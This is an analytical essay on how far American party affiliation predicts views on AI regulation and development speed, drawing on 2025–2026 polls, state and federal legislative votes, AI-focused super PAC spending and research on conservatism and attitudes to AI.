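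The first wave also shows how much naming a politician can widen the partisan gap. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, had she been president, would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Trump. 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points. The same people were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* is right that AI divides the parties less than most issues. Even on the Harris question, the gap was smaller for AI than for immigration or inflation. But the article goes too far in saying that the partisan gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing".

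Many Americans who like AI also want more regulation of it. Navigator found that 57% of people who love AI want more regulation, as do 62% of frequent users. In Annenberg's first wave, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country thought the government had done too little.

### When China is part of the question

Competition with China gives Republicans a reason to favor speed that is unrelated to free markets. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters in a December Fox News poll preferred careful development to manage the risks, while the other two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, but most Republicans still chose careful development.

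In May 2026, Politico's *Poll* asked voters whether they would prioritise making AI safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster, or developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China even if that meant fewer safeguards. The Fox question had not included the risk that caution might let China win. In Politico's results, Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety.

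Even MAGA voters were therefore no more inclined to race ahead on AI than to regulate it. Only 13% of all Trump voters thought the federal government should stay out and leave AI to the market, while about three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. They also split evenly, again 42% to 42%, on whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Support for Trump seems to matter more here than economics. MAGA voters were 12 points more likely than his other voters to say the administration had done enough to keep America in the lead on AI.

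Politico asked about China again in September. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether to accept slowing down, and perhaps falling behind China, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Many of them apparently believe that AI could be catastrophic and still do not want the US to slow down alone. Bannon, who wants to deal with China first, takes a similar view.

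An international agreement would remove the fear of slowing down alone, but it divides the parties more than most other proposals. In Fox's May poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The answers probably reflect people's views of international agreements in general, including those on trade and climate.

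AP-NORC found a similar pattern when it asked about priorities for the government. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that the government should treat human control of AI, protection for workers and technological innovation as very important. About eight in ten adults said this about human control, and about half said it about innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. People have carried these old disagreements over to AI. The parties hardly differed on innovation, although Republicans would be expected to value it more if accelerationism mapped onto the right.

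### How much party tells us about a person's answer

Percentage gaps are easier to judge when converted into correlations, which measure how closely two things go together. Zero means no relation, and one means that either can be predicted perfectly from the other.

Suppose we score each person one for being a Democrat and zero for being a Republican, and then one for giving a particular answer and zero for not giving it. If the two parties are the same size, the correlation is

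r = (gap ÷ 2) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

where *p* is the average of the two parties' shares. In Annenberg's first wave the shares were 77% and 53%, so the gap is 0.24 and *p* is 0.65. Half the gap is 0.12, the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 is 0.477, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.25.

The table applies the formula to the main questions, from the smallest gap to the largest. It leaves out independents, and Fox's figures on other countries are approximate.

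| Answer | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 | 0.05 |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Fox News (Balara), May | 83% | 77% | 6 | 0.08 |
| More regulation | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% | 13 | 0.14 |
| Coordinate with other countries | Fox News (Balara), May | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.20 |
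| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC (Labow), September | 76% | 54% | 22 | 0.23 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 | 0.24 |
| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 | 0.25 |
| Harris would have regulated AI better | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 | 0.66 |

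To see what these numbers mean, suppose you had to guess the party of each of 100 people, half of them Democrats, from a single answer. By tossing a coin, you would be right about 50 times. If you guessed "Democrat" for everyone who told YouGov that AI is advancing too quickly and "Republican" for everyone else, you would be right 52 or 53 times. With Navigator's question you would be right 56 or 57 times, and with Annenberg's first question about regulation, 62 times. With the answer about Harris and Trump, you would be right more than 82 times.

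Party accounts for 0.3% of the variation in people's answers to YouGov's question, 2% for Navigator's, 6% for Annenberg's in the first wave and 44% for the question about Harris (each figure is the square of the correlation). Party is therefore a very weak predictor of whether a particular person wants AI slowed or regulated, though it strongly predicts which politician they would like to do it.

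In every row, Democrats are more worried about speed or more favourable to rules than Republicans, so the mapping is right about the public to that extent. But a majority of Republicans also gave the supposedly left-wing answer in every row except the two about foreign countries and about Harris. The table gives little support to the idea that the partisan gap grows as pollsters move from pace to government, because questions about pace and questions about regulation both appear near the top and near the bottom.

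Expectations about AI divide Americans more than party does. In Annenberg's first wave, about 81% of those who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with about 46% of those who expected a positive effect. The gap was 35 points, compared with 24 between the parties. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of expectations because it leaves out the many people who expected equal good and bad. A general dislike of AI could also explain both the negative expectations and the view that the government had done too little. Still, the result is consistent with Field's finding that experts divide over how they picture the technology.

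### Local officials

Party often matters more to people who are deeply involved in politics, so the public's near-agreement might hide a sharper division among them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI. A year later, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans did.

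The first gap, 32 points, is wider than any in the recent polls of the public except the one about Harris. The second, 16 points, falls in the middle of them. By the formula above, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.19. However, Hatz and colleagues surveyed different officials each year, and the narrowing was not statistically significant. The comparison with the public is rough, because those polls came three years later and used different wording, but it does not suggest that officials in 2023 were much further apart than voters are now.

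Republican and Democratic officials in the survey differed more on taxes and basic income than on AI safety rules. Hatz and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale and adjusted for differences such as age, education and the kind of place the officials served. Republicans scored about 1.7 points lower than Democrats on a universal basic income and 1.3 points lower on higher corporate taxes, but only 0.6 points lower on rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The parties did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy, which 80% of all officials favoured.

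The parties therefore differed most over tax and welfare policies, which they had disagreed about long before anyone proposed them as responses to AI. They had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, though Republicans were slightly more pessimistic than Democrats about physical health and quality of life. This fits the weaker argument from free markets. These officials answered under a Democratic president, so dislike of Trump cannot explain why the Democrats among them wanted more regulation.

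### Answers that cost nothing

A sceptic could say that agreement on "regulation" means very little, because a person who tells a pollster they want more of it gives up nothing and need not know what any bill would do. The political scientist Philip Converse warned about this in 1964. He compared the same Americans' answers over several years on whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business. The pattern suggested that a small minority had firm opinions and most of the others were answering more or less at random.

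Many Americans know little about AI. In a March poll of 1,397 adults, reported in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 34% said they knew just some about AI and 19% hardly anything, while 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate its use. More than half of the local officials also told Hatz and colleagues that they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

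Americans also disagree about who should be in charge of regulating AI. In Fox's December poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. When Navigator let people pick three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, the most popular choice was independent experts outside both government and the industry, at 48%. A new federal agency, which Sanders wants, got 33%.

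Voters do not have much faith in the federal government either. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of the same voters doubted the government could regulate it properly. Some people must want regulation even though they expect the government to do it badly.

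Support for caution on AI falls when the question mentions a drawback. Most Republicans chose caution in Fox's December poll, but only 42% of MAGA voters chose safety once Politico told them that China might develop AI faster. The two polls covered different groups, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A pollster could measure it by mentioning the drawback to only half of a sample. For now, the large majorities for "more regulation" are best read as an upper limit on support for any actual law.

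Other evidence suggests that people are not answering at random. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between waves, and their views on new data centres in their area at 0.55. Random answers would have correlated near zero. Annenberg did not publish a correlation for its question about regulation, but the total share answering "too little" moved by less than three points in about four months, which could be chance.

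Unfamiliarity doesn't explain public worry about AI very well. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People who feel well informed are not always right, however.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI, or trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing it or banning some kinds of it. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. The finding about trust in government makes it slightly puzzling that most Democrats now want more regulation from an administration they mostly distrust. They may be thinking of government as an institution that will outlast Trump, or the risk they see in AI may matter more to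 them than their distrust.

Data centres are a more concrete issue, because people can picture one near their home. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 65% of 1,000 respondents opposed building one in their community. Republicans opposed it by 52% to 18%, and the strongest MAGA supporters by 42% to 25%. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Republicans were not just following their party's leaders, because their opposition grew while a Republican administration was promoting data centres.

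But people can oppose a data centre without wanting AI slowed. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Many of them might welcome the same building in another state. The rapid rise in opposition also shows that opinions about AI can change quickly when it affects people locally.

The public often wants AI restrained for different reasons than the safety-focused camp does. Many people who want more regulation are thinking about jobs, scams or their children. They may support a rule on chatbots for teenagers and have no opinion about training runs. When YouGov asked people about Yudkowsky's claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, without naming him, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Politico found that 63% saw a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity, but it asked only whether this could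 happen.

Sceptics have a good case, though a weakening one, for doubting how strongly people feel about AI. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, level with crime and taxes, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published five weeks before the midterm elections, reported that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. Many of those voters could still have backed a candidate who opposed such guardrails if they preferred that candidate's plans for prices or health care.

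## How legislators voted and whom AI money backed

Legislators' votes are a better test than polls of the claim that one party stands for speed and the other for safety, because legislators have to vote on an actual bill, sometimes against the wishes of donors or party leaders. Votes can still mislead, since legislators often vote on many unrelated measures at once, and some join the winning side when they know they have lost.

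### Safety bills in California and New York

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first major American bill against catastrophic risks from AI. His bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for catastrophic dangers and keep a way to shut them down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. In August 2024 the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Democrats held at least three-quarters of the seats in each chamber, so they did not need Republican votes, though at least a dozen Assembly Democrats must have voted no or not voted.

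Many of the bill's best-known opponents were also Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. Elon Musk, by then a Trump supporter, supported it. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it in September, objecting that it applied to large models however people used them and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. All five took the opposite position from the one their politics would suggest.

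A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to have a way to shut down their models.

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats and 103 of the 150 Assembly seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and 16 of the 47 Republican Assembly members voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

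Democrats wrote all three bills, but this is only weak evidence that Democrats favor AI safety laws and Republicans oppose them, because Democrats write most important bills in California and New York. The hardest fight, over SB 1047, was largely among Democrats, and most of New York's Republican senators voted for that state's law.

### The ban on state AI laws

The most partisan vote on AI and one of the least partisan were both about preempting state laws, and they took place within seven weeks of each other. In May 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Radical Compliance's *GOP Moves Ban on State AI Laws* reports that in the House Energy and Commerce Committee all 29 Republicans voted for the ban and all 24 Democrats voted against it. The full House passed the budget bill by 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level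 AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The full House vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because the bill also covered taxes, health care and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the result to a few Republicans, who argued that the ban would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors had also written to Congress to oppose the ban.

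Republicans were less united than the 99 votes to remove the ban suggest. The party held 53 seats, so four Republicans voting with the Democrats were enough to remove it. Once a compromise had collapsed and the ban was certain to fail, its supporters had no reason to go on record for an unpopular cause, and even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. The vote shows that at least a few Republican senators were willing to defy the technology industry and the White House, but not that all 52 who voted to remove the ban wanted states to regulate AI.

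Trump tried again that November, urging Congress to block state AI laws and suggesting it use the annual defence bill to do so. Congress left preemption out of the bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published the next attempt, a draft bill that combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of the leading companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

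Audits had better prospects on their own. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate bipartisan bill in July that took up the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports. In June, the House Science Committee also approved two modest AI bills by 29 votes to 0. One would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data to train AI.

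Congress had still not passed preemption or a safety law when alarm over AI reached Washington in September. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until members passed safeguards.

Support for preemption is also an imperfect measure of how fast legislators want AI to develop, because someone might want to override state laws to impose a strict national one. The committee's party-line vote shows that Republican leaders had adopted the industry's position on who should make the rules, but members' own views on pace could have been quite different.

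### State legislators before ChatGPT

The best statistical study of legislators' votes is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024). It draws on a database of 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022, 27 of which became law. It covers 32 votes on final passage, which gave about 3,000 individual legislators' votes to analyse. Two readers sorted the bills into those that protected the public from misuse of AI, for example by forbidding insurers to discriminate, and all the rest, most of which promoted economic development.

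Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for a consumer-protection bill (an estimated 84% versus 99.8%), after adjusting for ideology, the state's economy and other differences. Conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, regardless of party. Because Republicans tend to be more conservative, the total gap between the parties was probably larger than 16 points.

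Neither party nor ideology made a clear difference to votes on the other bills. Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that Republicans supported bills to develop a state's AI industry more than Democrats did. Such a gap would be expected if Republicans were the party of acceleration.

The study has limits as evidence about the present debate. It leaves out proposals that one party blocked before a final vote, and most bills that reach a final vote pass easily. The bills it covers concerned discrimination, facial recognition and similar harms, which matter more to critics of present-day AI than to people who fear a catastrophe. In *Making AI policy*, a Niskanen Center interview, Parinandi calls the study "already dated" because its data end in 2022.

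Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), help explain where the partisan difference came from. In the winter of 2021–22 they invited all 7,355 state legislators they could reach to take a survey, and 129 offices responded. The parties hardly differed on whether AI was risky. Given two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that called its benefits tremendous and its risks manageable. The parties differed much more on what government should do, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Because there were so few respondents, the margin of error on that 29-point gap is about 18 points, but the true gap is very unlikely to be zero.

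They also studied how legislatures passed four laws. In Idaho, a Republican sponsor wanted to regulate software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. His original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, so he dropped the requirement and kept only a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked. The heavily Republican legislature passed the bill unanimously, even though the bill denied companies trade-secret protection.

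Colorado's legislature split exactly along party lines in 2021 over a bill to stop insurers' algorithms from discriminating. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce testified against it, and civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. A year later the state restricted the use of facial recognition by police and schools, and some of the Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for the restrictions. The facial recognition bill was arguably stricter, since it stopped some purchases altogether. But six academics had testified for it, and race was only one of several concerns in the debate.

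Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties divided over AI bills that revived an older dispute, especially about race or the size of government. Legislators were more willing to cooperate when they saw a new problem, such as software whose workings nobody could inspect. This is consistent with the weaker free-market argument. Republican legislators worried about AI nearly as much as Democrats did, and objected mainly to certain remedies.

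### A Democratic arm and a Republican arm

AI-focused super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates) spent $72.3 million in the 2026 elections, by Gage's count of early November. Groups that want safeguards spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million. Gage's count relies on a tracker run by the publication Transformer, which draws on official filings every six hours, according to *About This Tracker*. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

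Leading the Future is the largest pro-industry network. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network supports a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Public First, the main network on the other side, has received $40 million from Anthropic and supports binding rules for the leading AI companies.

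Both networks run separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy, Republicans through Defending Our Values, and both parties through a third committee, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

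Each network spends on both parties, apparently because it believes it can find allies in both, or at least that it can't risk leaving either party to the other side. If Republicans reliably favored speed and Democrats favored safety, the industry would just help Republicans win seats, and safety advocates would do the same for Democrats. Having separate arms for each party also lets a network give Republican and Democratic voters different messages.

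This is better evidence about Public First than about Leading the Future. Industries usually cultivate whoever might hold power, and the cryptocurrency industry used the same two-arm structure in 2024. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC in 2025, so Leading the Future's donors were not necessarily neutral even though the network itself was even-handed. Public First had more reason to favor one party, because Democrats were already friendlier to regulation, but it still spent money on Republican candidates.

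More money was spent supporting Democrats than Republicans during the primaries. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, counted $21.6 million in support of Democrats up to 22 June, $16.8 million in support of Republicans, $8.6 million against Democrats, and less than $100,000 against Republicans. These totals combine spending by pro-industry and safety groups, so they do not show which party each side favoured.

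Nearly all of the money against Democrats went into one race. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary would in effect decide the election. Defeating him there could not have gained Republicans a seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, the industry's most expensive campaign of the year, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an early advertisement warning that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who, Stan notes, had also campaigned on AI safety.

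Smaller groups were more partisan. Alliance for a Better Future, which is pro-AI, backed Republican candidates for the Senate. Two AI Populist committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked politicians they associated with the AI industry. Nine of their ten targets in the general election were Republicans. Gage writes that the two committees want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry.

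Donations from AI companies' staff are less informative. Technology workers have long given mostly to Democrats, so a total by party would reflect their opinions on many issues besides AI, such as abortion and immigration. Donations to AI-focused committees are more useful, and they show that colleagues disagree. While OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future, some OpenAI employees joined Anthropic staff in funding Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First.

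### Winning and losing in a Democratic year

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger over data centres. Among candidates backed by safety money, Democrats seemed to do well. Public First backed the winners in districts in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, as well as Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was giving up. Four of the Republicans it backed lost, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Three Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost competitive races, including South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent the most in the general election.

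A simple comparison suggests that AI money had little to do with these results. Eleven races remain after excluding Wiener's seat, which a Democrat was always going to hold, and the safe seats that Leading the Future won. Democrats won ten of the eleven, while candidates favoured by the safety side (those whom Public First backed or whose opponents had money from Leading the Future) won only seven. In Florida's 25th district the usual pairing was reversed: industry money went to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and safety money went to his Republican opponent.

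Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so most Republicans in close races would have lost with or without help from either network. Researchers would have to compare Republicans who received the money with similar Republicans in similar districts who did not to measure its effect. The Populists' perfect record likewise doesn't show that their attacks worked, because they mostly attacked Republicans in a bad year for Republicans.

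CNBC reported earlier that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by then had won their primaries, but a group can achieve a high success rate by choosing likely winners. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that most of the races the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent money on were for safe seats. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been called by the next morning.

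### Forty of 41

Local votes on data centres were less affected by the Democratic wave because they were about buildings rather than parties. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures, and the industry lost all of them except one in Harwood, North Dakota.

The industry won only one of the measures, so Republican and Democratic places mostly voted alike. Almost 20 were in Ohio, which Trump has won three times. Republican places may still have opposed data centres by smaller margins, and these towns were not typical, because people rarely organise a ballot measure unless some residents object to a project. But if Republican voters had followed Trump, who wrote days before September that communities should want data centres unless they wished to be "backwards and poor", the industry should have won more than once.

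Members of Congress are much more divided on the subject than voters are. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. On data centres, the average Republican scored 3.64 and the average Democrat 1.97, a gap of more than two-fifths of the scale. The parties' averages were close on the other four topics: safety, regulation, jobs and the economy, and national security. The scores involve a good deal of judgement, and close averages can hide wide disagreement within each party, but no other measure covers all of Congress.

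Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known at the time to have lost were boosters. This would suggest that voters punished them for being boosters only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats, and the article does not give that figure.

Democrats can be sceptical of data centres without wanting to stop them. Sanders's bill for a national moratorium had no co-sponsors in the Senate by September, and the House version had 14, all Democrats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. Governors have to deal with the people who live near data centres. The same article reports that two governors who used to promote data centres, the Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had both moved to pause or restrict some projects.

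### Does party predict more about legislators than voters?

The formula used to calculate correlations for the public also works for legislators. It again treats the parties as equal in size. The figures for state votes are Parinandi and colleagues' estimates.

| Legislators' vote or opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22: AI's social risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 | 0.07 |
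| US Senate, July 2025: remove the ban on state AI laws | 100% | 98% | 2 | 0.10 |
| State legislators, 2021–22: prefer formal regulation | 67% | 38% | 29 | 0.29 |
| State votes, 2019–22: pass a consumer-protection AI bill | 99.8% | 84% | 16 | 0.29 |
| House committee, May 2025: oppose the ban on state AI laws | 100% | 0% | 100 | 1.00 |

Among voters, the correlations on policy questions ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Party therefore predicts state legislators' views on regulation slightly better than voters', but it predicts concern about the risks equally poorly in both groups. The comparison is rough because the legislators answered different questions several years earlier.

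Party matters most when leaders turn a vote into a test of loyalty. The House committee and the Senate considered essentially the same ban, but party predicted every vote in the committee and almost none in the Senate. In the committee, Republicans were defending their president's budget. By the time the Senate voted, the ban threatened that budget, and removing it was the quickest way to get the rest passed. The difference between the votes probably doesn't mean that House and Senate Republicans held opposite views of AI. Voters don't face this pressure from party leaders, which is one reason their answers vary less from one question to the next.

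Data centres offer the fairest comparison between voters and legislators because there is recent evidence on both. Most Democrats and most Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey opposed new data centres in their area, but in Congress the average Democrat and the average Republican were on opposite sides. On this issue, party predicts a politician's position better than a voter's, and it is Republican politicians who have moved away from their own supporters.

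## Whether the link between party and AI views has been stable

Republican voters and politicians disagree about data centres. Which group changes its view will depend partly on why opinions cluster into left-wing and right-wing sets.

### Principles and coalitions

An American who opposes gun control will probably also want lower taxes and stricter limits on abortion, although none of these opinions follows from the others. Essentialists think a deeper principle or temperament produces all three. In 2003 the psychologist John Jost and his colleagues proposed that conservatives resist change and accept inequality, and that both attitudes help them cope with threat and uncertainty. If something like this is right, people should divide over a new issue such as AI in the same way everywhere, even without guidance from politicians.

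Hyrum Lewis, a historian, and his brother Verlan, a political scientist, reject essentialism in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023). According to their social theory, people join a side because of their family, their friends or one issue they care about. They adopt the side's other opinions out of loyalty, and then invent a principle that seems to connect them. As evidence, the Lewises point out that the opinions attached to each label change over time. Republican leaders championed free trade until Trump imposed tariffs, and many Republican voters changed their views to match his.

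The political scientist Hans Noel argues that writers combine positions on separate issues into ideologies. He studied American opinion journalism from 1830 to 1990 and found that by about 1950 the writers who supported the welfare state had largely come to support civil rights too. Democrats in Congress, who still had a powerful segregationist wing, took much longer. If politicians usually adopt the combinations that writers have put together, a columnist who describes "doomers" as leftists is helping to make concern about AI risk a left-wing position.

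Philip Converse used the term "constraint" for what both theories try to explain, which is how well we can predict a person's other opinions once we know one of them. He thought that logic supplied rather little of it, and that most people learned from others which ideas go together. If so, constraint should be stronger among people close to politics. When he compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with ordinary voters, the candidates' opinions on domestic issues correlated at 0.53 on average and the voters' at 0.23 (on a measure that usually runs higher than an ordinary correlation).

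Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto tested whether right-wing views on culture and economics go together elsewhere as they do in the United States. In surveys from 99 countries, they usually did not. More often, people who wanted to preserve traditional morals also wanted the state to protect jobs and incomes, so the main contrast was between protection and freedom. Someone who wants both kinds of protection has two reasons to restrain AI but no obvious place on a left–right scale. Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, in *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, found limited evidence of this pattern in Toronto in 2023. Voters for the left-wing New Democrats and the right-wing populist People's Party supported AI less than Liberals and Conservatives did, though only 76 People's Party voters took part.

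Essentialism makes opposite predictions about AI depending on what the essence of the right is. If it is trust in markets, the right should always be friendlier than the left to AI companies and more hostile to rules. If it is dislike of change, the right should always be warier of AI. Either way, which side is warier should not depend on who is president. The social theory predicts weak or haphazard differences until leaders take sides, then a gap that opens first among people who follow politics closely. It also allows the gap to reverse if the leaders switch positions.

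### Driverless cars and playlists

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that conservatives dislike change. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) ran five online studies and found conservatives less comfortable with AI than liberals, which is the opposite of what linking the right with accelerationism would predict.

The 400 people in the first study read a short introduction to AI, which mentioned job losses and the possibility that AI might develop its own goals and hurt humans. They then rated how risky AI seemed and how comfortable they would be relying on it. More conservative people were less comfortable with AI that drives cars or diagnoses diseases, apparently because they thought it riskier. The results were much the same for economic and social conservatism. This is some evidence against the idea that free-market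 views make people welcome AI, but the two kinds of conservatism are hard to separate because many Americans hold both.

In the second study, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with each of 27 tasks, which a separate group had rated by how much depended on doing them well. Conservatives trusted AI a little less than liberals did with serious tasks, such as flying a plane or hiring staff, but no less with trivial ones, such as recommending films. The third study randomly assigned about 500 people to consider either a driverless car or a music recommender. Conservatives saw more risk than liberals did in the car, but not in the music recommender.

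These effects are small. In the first study, social conservatism alone explained 4% of the variation in people's comfort with driverless cars and 1% for medical diagnosis. The effect in the second study was even smaller.

*Swipe right* (Paul, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In six studies with 1,548 participants, conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept AI recommendations for films, music and recipes. This paper too attributes the difference to resistance to change. Most people believe that AI bases its recommendations on their past choices, so they expect more of the same, which appeals to conservatives because they like consistency. The difference shrank when participants realised that the AI knew nothing about their past choices.

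The same temperament can make people more or less open to AI, depending on its use. A driverless car replaces a familiar activity with an unfamiliar one that could kill somebody, while a playlist based on last year's favourites changes little. The two sets of studies disagree slightly about music and films, where Paul and colleagues found a political difference and Castelo and Ward did not. However, they asked different questions, and neither team found conservatives more willing to trust AI with anything dangerous.

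This rescues the temperament theory but limits what it can predict. If a conservative's reaction depends on whether a use of AI preserves or disrupts what they value, the theory can't predict their view of AI policy without knowing how they picture the technology. A conservative who imagines AI replacing teachers will want it slowed, while one who imagines China overtaking America may see slowing down as the dangerous change. Neither team asked about the pace of development or about laws.

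In their last two studies, Castelo and Ward tried to make conservatives more favorable to AI. One text argued that medical AI would reduce the number of diseased Americans, that innovation was an American tradition and that good health was a patriotic cause. Conservatives who read it were no keener on medical AI than conservatives who read an argument about fairness and equal access. Neither text mentioned a party or a politician, so the result doesn't show how conservatives would have reacted to an endorsement from Trump.

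### Worry changed sides

Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans used to be the more concerned party. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were mainly concerned, and the Republican figure was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew (2025). In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were mainly concerned. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats for June 2025. The national figure had hardly changed since 2023 because concern had fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats.

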